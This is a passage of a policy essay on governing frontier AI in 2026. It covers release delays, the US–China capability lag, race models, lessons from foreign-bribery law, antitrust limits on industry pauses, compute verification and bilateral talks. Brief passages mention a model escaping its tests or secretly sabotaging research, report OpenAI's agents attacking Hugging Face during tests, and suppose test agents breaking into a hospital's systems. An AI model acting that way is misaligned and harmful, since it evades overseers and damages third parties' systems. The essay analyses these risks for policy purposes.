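Castro also thinks that governments should repair weak software rather than hold back the models that expose its weaknesses. Delaying a model like Mythos keeps it from far more defenders than attackers, because most people who would use it are honest. This matters less if one attacker can do more damage than thousands of defenders can prevent in the same month. But that comparison changes as repairs progress, so the government should repeat it before extending a delay.

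Many defenders can also use models that are already public, so they lose less by waiting for a new one. Anthropic says its customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which is publicly available, to fix more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks, mostly in their own code. Public models do little for defenders who need to find flaws that only the newest model can detect. A small hospital with no security staff would gain little from early access to any model, and may be safer if its software supplier gets the model first.

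### More time for secret internal use

A release delay may increase a developer's internal use of the model, because the developer can shift computing capacity from the launch to research, including research on the model's successor. If the greatest danger is a model that escapes its tests or secretly sabotages research, the delay could therefore be harmful.

The developer would probably keep using the model internally after release too, so a delay doesn't create the danger. It does make outside researchers wait longer to examine the model and warn about its behaviour. Giving some of them early access would solve part of this problem, but they would see only how the model behaves for them, not what the developer's own agents are doing.

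OpenAI recognises in its blueprint that evaluations before release may show governments too little of how the models are developing. It proposes periodic outside assessments that would also cover powerful models in internal use and how the developer monitors them. An evaluation tied to internal use would start earlier than one tied to release, and a company couldn't avoid it by not releasing its best model. During a delay, the government could require weekly incident reports and limit new internal uses of the model.

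## Acting alone or with other countries

A government can only punish or delay companies under its jurisdiction. Critics of strict national rules argue that a country acting alone would hold back its own developers without becoming safer, because others would build the same models abroad. They assume that foreign developers would carry on, that they are close behind, and that their models would reach the same users or cause harm across borders. They also assume that companies could escape the rule by leaving, withholding products or getting another government to protect them.

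All of these assumptions are partly true, but how much they matter depends on the sanction. A $10 million audit costs a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue less than two hours of that revenue, so requiring one would give its foreign rivals almost no advantage, while a six-month halt in training could give them a large one.

### Would foreign developers carry on?

The strongest developers outside the United States are mostly Chinese, and they would have no reason to stop just because the US government had stopped OpenAI. They might not be able to keep up their present speed, though, because they depend on American companies for chips and, probably, for models to copy.

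Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while they tried to build their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department's November rules on overseas data centres require exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company is headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because it can get fewer chips.

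Chinese developers may also rely on distillation, which means training their models on American models' answers. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, describes new American defences against distillation, though several Chinese laboratories deny that it explains their progress.

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that China's other supposed advantages would not help it much during a pause. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace missing chips. This is a good reason to doubt that Chinese developers would suddenly speed up, but they could overtake a leader that has stopped without speeding up.

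### How far behind are they?

Most estimates concern open-weight models, which anyone can test, and the best of these are mostly Chinese. In Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

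Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap in hacking skills between leading open-weight models and the frontier was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In the United States, CAISI (2026) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

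| Estimate by | Model or group tested | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight models, early 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

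The true gap could be smaller or larger than these figures. AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also had few simulated attacks to compare, and considers them weaker evidence than its 70 short tasks. But *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks, which developers can train towards, understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, although its data are imperfect. If the same were true of Epoch's index, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four.

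A lag is also a backward-looking measure, since it shows how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that score. But the best closed model already scored 60, and nobody could know how long GLM's developer would need to match it. AISI gives a similar warning about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

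Opinions about the gap between Chinese and American AI can change quickly, as they did after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in one test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. British and American government testers then found that Kimi K3 was well below the newest American models at hacking (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). Later in the year, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark, and a small difference near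 the top of a test can represent months of work.

By late November, the leading Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading American model scored 65. According to Tom's Hardware, the American lead could grow to nine months if the limits on chips and copying hold. Legislators probably can't estimate the lead more precisely than four to nine months, so a delay that is safe only if the lead is exactly seven months is risky.

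### What a halt does to a lead

Suppose the leading country is four months ahead and stops all frontier development for six months. If the follower keeps going at full speed, the leader ends up two months behind. If the follower moves at half speed because it has no new models to copy, it makes three months of progress and the leader is still one month ahead.

The half-speed case is probably too hopeful. A follower that is four months behind can keep copying the leader's existing models until it reaches their level. If it stays at full speed for those four months and slows to half speed for the last two, it finishes one month ahead of the leader. To prevent this, the leader would have to block copying of the models it already sells.

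A release delay is different because the developer can go on improving its models internally.

| What the leader does for six months | Follower's speed | Leader's position in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Halts development | Full | 2 months behind |
| Halts development | Half | 1 month ahead |
| Delays releases, continues internally | Full | 4 months ahead |
| Delays releases, continues internally | Half | 7 months ahead |

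A leader whose internal models are four months ahead could still lose customers during a release delay. Six months into the delay, a follower that released its models immediately would be selling models two months ahead of the leader's. With a 30-day delay, the leader's public models would still be about three months ahead. Lost sales could eventually leave the leader with less money for training.

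### A model of two racing teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analysed how a close race affects safety. In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The winner's level of precautions is the chance that it avoids a disaster that would ruin everyone.

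A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader then takes precautions of Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams, or full precautions if Δ is larger than e. If it took more, the follower would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader takes 40% of full precautions and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the lead would raise that chance to 80%.

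The table shows the surprising result of adding a legal minimum for precautions to this model. It uses the same lead and enmity, with the follower's precautions rounded up very slightly.

| Legal minimum | Who wins | Winner's precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 40% | 60% |
| 50%, leader only | Follower | 30% | 70% |
| 100%, leader only | Follower | 80% | 20% |
| 100%, both teams | Leader | 100% | 0% |

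A moderate rule on the leading country alone makes disaster more likely, because the follower can overtake by being less careful than the leader was before the rule. A very strict rule on the leader alone makes disaster much less likely, since the follower no longer has to take many risks to win, but the follower then wins. Only a joint rule gives the leading country both safety and the lead.

The model assumes a single winner and a single finish, whereas real developers release AI models every few weeks and can add precautions later. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. Monitoring agents during tests may slow a team very little, and the model gives no reason to avoid imposing such a measure alone.

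Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities. This doesn't mean that inspections are harmful, because the teams in their model can't make agreements, while inspectors would mainly check whether the other side is keeping one.

### Two kinds of race

Whether two countries can both hold back depends on what each would do if it trusted the other to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In an assurance game, each would rather hold back if the other does too. The numbers below are invented payoffs to one country.

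| Game and choice | Other country holds back | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Assurance game: hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game: race | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing the other country's intentions doesn't change what a country should do, because racing is the better choice whatever the other does. An agreement therefore needs penalties large enough to make holding back the better choice. In the assurance game, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will. Inspections could raise its confidence above that level, even without penalties.

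The incentives are closer to the assurance game for officials who mainly fear losing control of AI, since winning a race to build something uncontrollable is worth little, and closer to the prisoner's dilemma for those who mainly want military or commercial advantage. Both governments probably have officials of both kinds, so neither game fully describes the contest.

### Harm that comes from abroad

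If California delays a model's release, a criminal in Ohio can still download a Chinese model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did so without refusing. Open models are also cheap. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack.

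But these models become dangerous some months after the American ones do, and defenders can use that time. By the estimate in the previous section, finding a flaw, repairing it and getting users to install the repair takes about 73 days. With a four-month lag, the repair would be in place about seven weeks before an open model could find the same flaw. A release delay shorter than the lag can therefore work even if no other country copies it. Extending the delay past the lag helps much less, because attackers can then use an open model instead.

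Some harm has nothing to do with foreign developers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, and better American rules on testing might have prevented that regardless of what happened in China. If domestic developers cause 60% of the expected harm to a country and a new rule halves the harm they cause, total harm falls by 30%. If customers then switch to foreign models and the harm from those rises by a quarter, total harm still falls by 20%.

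Cutting off foreign customers could make such switching more common. After the Fable 5 order, the British defence institute RUSI warned in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that other countries might rely more on open-weight models or try to build their own. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and a group of British companies has announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Some of this began before the order, so RUSI's account is better treated as a prediction than as a measurement of the order's effects. A rule that delays access equally for everyone should cause less resentment than one that singles out foreigners.

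### Companies that withhold products

Companies often threaten to leave a market but seldom leave for long. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave.

Withholding a single product is much more common. Google launched its Bard chatbot in most of the world in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after it had addressed some of the Irish privacy regulator's concerns. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence in the EU because of the bloc's competition rules, and brought it to European iPhones the following spring. Meta's licences for some versions of its Llama models bar European developers from using them.

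Bard and Apple Intelligence reached Europeans late, so some of the burden of the rules fell on users there. A few weeks' wait may be acceptable if the developer uses it to fix a real problem. It is harder to justify if the company is mainly trying to make a law unpopular, and outsiders can't easily tell which is happening. Meta's restriction may not even protect Europeans, because anyone can copy published weights.

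A company can also ask its own government for help. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign fines and taxes on American technology companies. In September the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump threatened a trade investigation. After the Commission fined X €120 million in December, the State Department barred five Europeans from visiting the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's technology laws.

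These threats didn't stop either fine. They could still reduce the expected penalty for the next breach, since an official who expects tariffs on European cars has a reason to open fewer cases or settle for less. Bloomberg notes that formal EU cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with Washington. The EU has had an "anti-coercion" law since 2023 that lets it retaliate against economic pressure, which makes such threats riskier for the United States.

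Canada gave way much faster. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its planned tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, so it had far more to lose than the EU.

### What a large market can impose

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread to other countries through companies' own decisions. A company that has to meet a strict rule in one large market may follow it everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more. In her account, this requires a large market, regulators able to enforce strict rules, customers who can't easily move elsewhere, and a product that is expensive to adapt for separate markets.

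AI fits the last condition only in part. A developer trains a model once, so if European law requires testing for dangerous abilities before release, Americans benefit from the same test. It would make little sense to fix a flaw only in the European copy. But a developer can easily set a different launch date for each country or switch off one feature in Europe. The EU is therefore more likely to change how developers test models worldwide than to change when they release them elsewhere.

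Companies responded differently to the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. When it took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users in Asia, Africa, Australia and Latin America off contracts with its Irish subsidiary so that the GDPR wouldn't cover them.

Market size also limits the fine a country can credibly threaten. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual worldwide revenue, including $10 billion from Europe. If Europe fined it 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion, the developer would probably pay and stay in the market. If a small country that provides 0.5% of the developer's revenue, or $250 million a year, imposed the same fine, it would equal six years of revenue from that country, and the developer could save money by leaving. A small country would do better to base its fines on local revenue, or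 to ask for something that requires little extra work, such as an incident report the developer has already written for someone else.

Small countries can have other kinds of leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has kept those machines from China since 2019. That decision has probably slowed Chinese AI more than any fine could, although it came after heavy American pressure.

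The risks of acting alone therefore differ between the United States and the EU. A leading American developer can hardly move abroad, because its staff and most of its data centres are in the United States and it would need American permission to take its chips to many countries. The serious risk for the United States is losing its lead in AI. The EU has few leading developers to hold back, so its greater risks are products arriving late and American retaliation.

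### How foreign bribery became a shared offence

In the 1970s more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable payments abroad totalling over $300 million. Congress responded in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which made it a crime to bribe foreign officials. Few other countries had a similar law. Germany allowed companies to deduct foreign bribes from their taxes until 1999.

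American companies complained that they were losing contracts to rivals who could still pay bribes. Congress kept the law, but in 1988 it asked the president to seek an agreement with other wealthy countries. They signed an anti-bribery convention in December 1997 through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Each country that joined had to make foreign bribery a crime and let the others review how well it enforced that law.

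Economists disagree about how much business American companies lost because of the law against foreign bribery while the United States was the only country with one. Hines (1995) found that American business in countries where bribery was common fell sharply after 1977. Wei (2000) found that American investors avoided corrupt countries, but not clearly more than investors from other rich countries did. If Wei is right, the law either cost American companies less than they claimed or changed their conduct less than Congress hoped.

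The evidence for joint action is stronger. Cuervo-Cazurra (2008) found that investors from countries that had adopted the OECD anti-bribery convention became more wary of investing in corrupt countries. Jensen and Malesky (2018) surveyed foreign companies in Vietnam, using a technique that let managers reveal bribery without individually admitting to it. Companies from member countries bribed less after the OECD began a tougher round of reviews. Signing the convention seems to have mattered less on its own than the prospect that other governments would check compliance.

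Some of the gains may have been offset. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) used the same Vietnamese surveys and found signs that companies from countries outside the convention bribed more as their competitors stopped. China has never joined the convention. An AI agreement among democracies could have the same weakness.

Enforcement is also uneven. Transparency International judged in 2022 that only two of the 47 exporting countries it examined, the United States and Switzerland, were actively enforcing their foreign bribery laws. In February 2025 Trump paused new American cases for several months, saying that the law put American companies at a disadvantage. Companies had made the same complaint in the 1970s, and the convention was supposed to have resolved it long before 2025.

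The United States helped get other countries to punish foreign bribery by prosecuting foreign companies as well as its own. It could prosecute any company whose shares traded in New York, and in 2008 the German company Siemens paid about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities. Siemens' rivals then had a reason to want the same rules everywhere. An American AI law could similarly cover any developer that sells to Americans, though it would be hard to enforce against one that only publishes model weights.

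The convention came 20 years after the American law. That is 60 times as long as a four-month lead, so AI legislators can't rely on other countries joining in time to save a rule that slows development a lot. This history supports starting alone with measures that slow development only a little, such as audits and incident reports, and making more disruptive measures depend on what other countries do. For instance, a law could allow a long halt in training only if the president certified that the other main countries had agreed to one.

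### Agreements between companies

Developers could also agree on a pause without waiting for governments. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model should stop some of its work and tell the others, who would then stop similar work. They would resume after studying the danger and putting safeguards in place. The agreement could be informal or part of a contract, or the developers could share an auditor who tells them all when to stop. A government could also require this procedure by law.

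Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to private agreements between AI developers to delay releases. In the United States, competitors who agree to produce less usually break the Sherman Act, and the managers involved can go to prison. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models, customers would have fewer products to choose from and might pay more for the old ones.

A safety motive may not protect developers from antitrust law if they agree with each other to delay releases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers could reply that they would be agreeing on a safety standard rather than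 on prices, and courts accept many industry standards. But a standard that keeps every new model off the market for six months looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

Companies take less legal risk if each decides on its own to pause, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, without making a deal with the others. They can also jointly ask a government to impose a pause on all of them, since American law generally protects joint lobbying. Congress could pass a narrow antitrust exemption for pauses that follow a failed safety test, with a time limit and a ban on discussing prices. Those limits would also protect customers if a group of large developers used "safety" to keep a newcomer out.

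### Checking that the other side has stopped

Anyone can see whether a country's developers have released a model, so a joint release delay needs few inspectors. A joint halt in training needs many more, because a developer can train a model in secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, and the convention had no inspectors to look for it.

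Training a frontier model is harder to hide than running a biology laboratory, because it needs thousands of advanced chips and as much electricity as a town. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could use the chips to check what developers report. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. The developer would report each large training run, and inspectors would check a sample of the records against that report. Governments would also track sales of advanced chips, because building a secret data centre would leave a suspicious number of them unaccounted for.

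Nobody has built such a system on the necessary scale. Many chips already in use lack the required software, and some Chinese ones come from Huawei, whose sales the United States can't track. Inspectors would also have to tell forbidden training from ordinary use, which is becoming harder as developers improve models by having them solve huge numbers of problems. Both governments would worry that the inspectors were spies.

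Inspections can be useful even if they miss some violations. If inspectors had a 20% chance each month of noticing a secret training run, they would catch about 74% of six-month runs before they ended. This might be enough in an assurance game, where each country only needs reasonable confidence that the other will comply. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would also need a penalty it could impose quickly, such as stopping chip sales or restarting its own training.

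### Proposals and talks in 2026

Slowing AI development became a mainstream proposal within the industry during 2026. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same. The companies would need protection from antitrust law to coordinate their pace.

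Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would "pull ahead". This would allow a total slowdown of about four months by Epoch's estimate of the lead, or about eight by CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek. Delaying a release would use up none of that time if the developer continued its work internally.

Qian objects that nobody in Washington can say how large a lead would be enough. People there told Qian that the United States should first get further ahead and then slow down. The plan for getting ahead includes developing American AI faster, in part by using AI to improve AI, the kind of progress that most worries supporters of a slowdown. Without a number agreed in advance, officials can always say the lead is still too small. Amodei's worry is still reasonable, because a government that misjudged the lead by four months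 might not be able to recover it.

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At a White House summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a new dialogue on its risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The governments also promised a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They published nearly identical texts, except that the American one called the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese one called it AI (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

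On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could matter for sanctions because, if both countries used similar tests, each could delay a model that failed and know roughly how the other would have treated it.

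Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua said Xi had called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders also agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. Bessent's account, as Reuters reported it, does not mention this broader agreement, so researchers should look for an official text before relying on BigGo's claim.

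Neither Bessent nor Xinhua described any limit on training, joint release delay or penalty. At the same summit Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the dispute over chips also continued. Bessent argued that staying ahead was America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is hard to reconcile with a long American pause.

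The incident channel is the part of these talks most likely to help soon. If an American developer's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems during a test, Washington could use the channel to explain that it wasn't an attack and how it was responding. Any fine or suspension would still be imposed under American law. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
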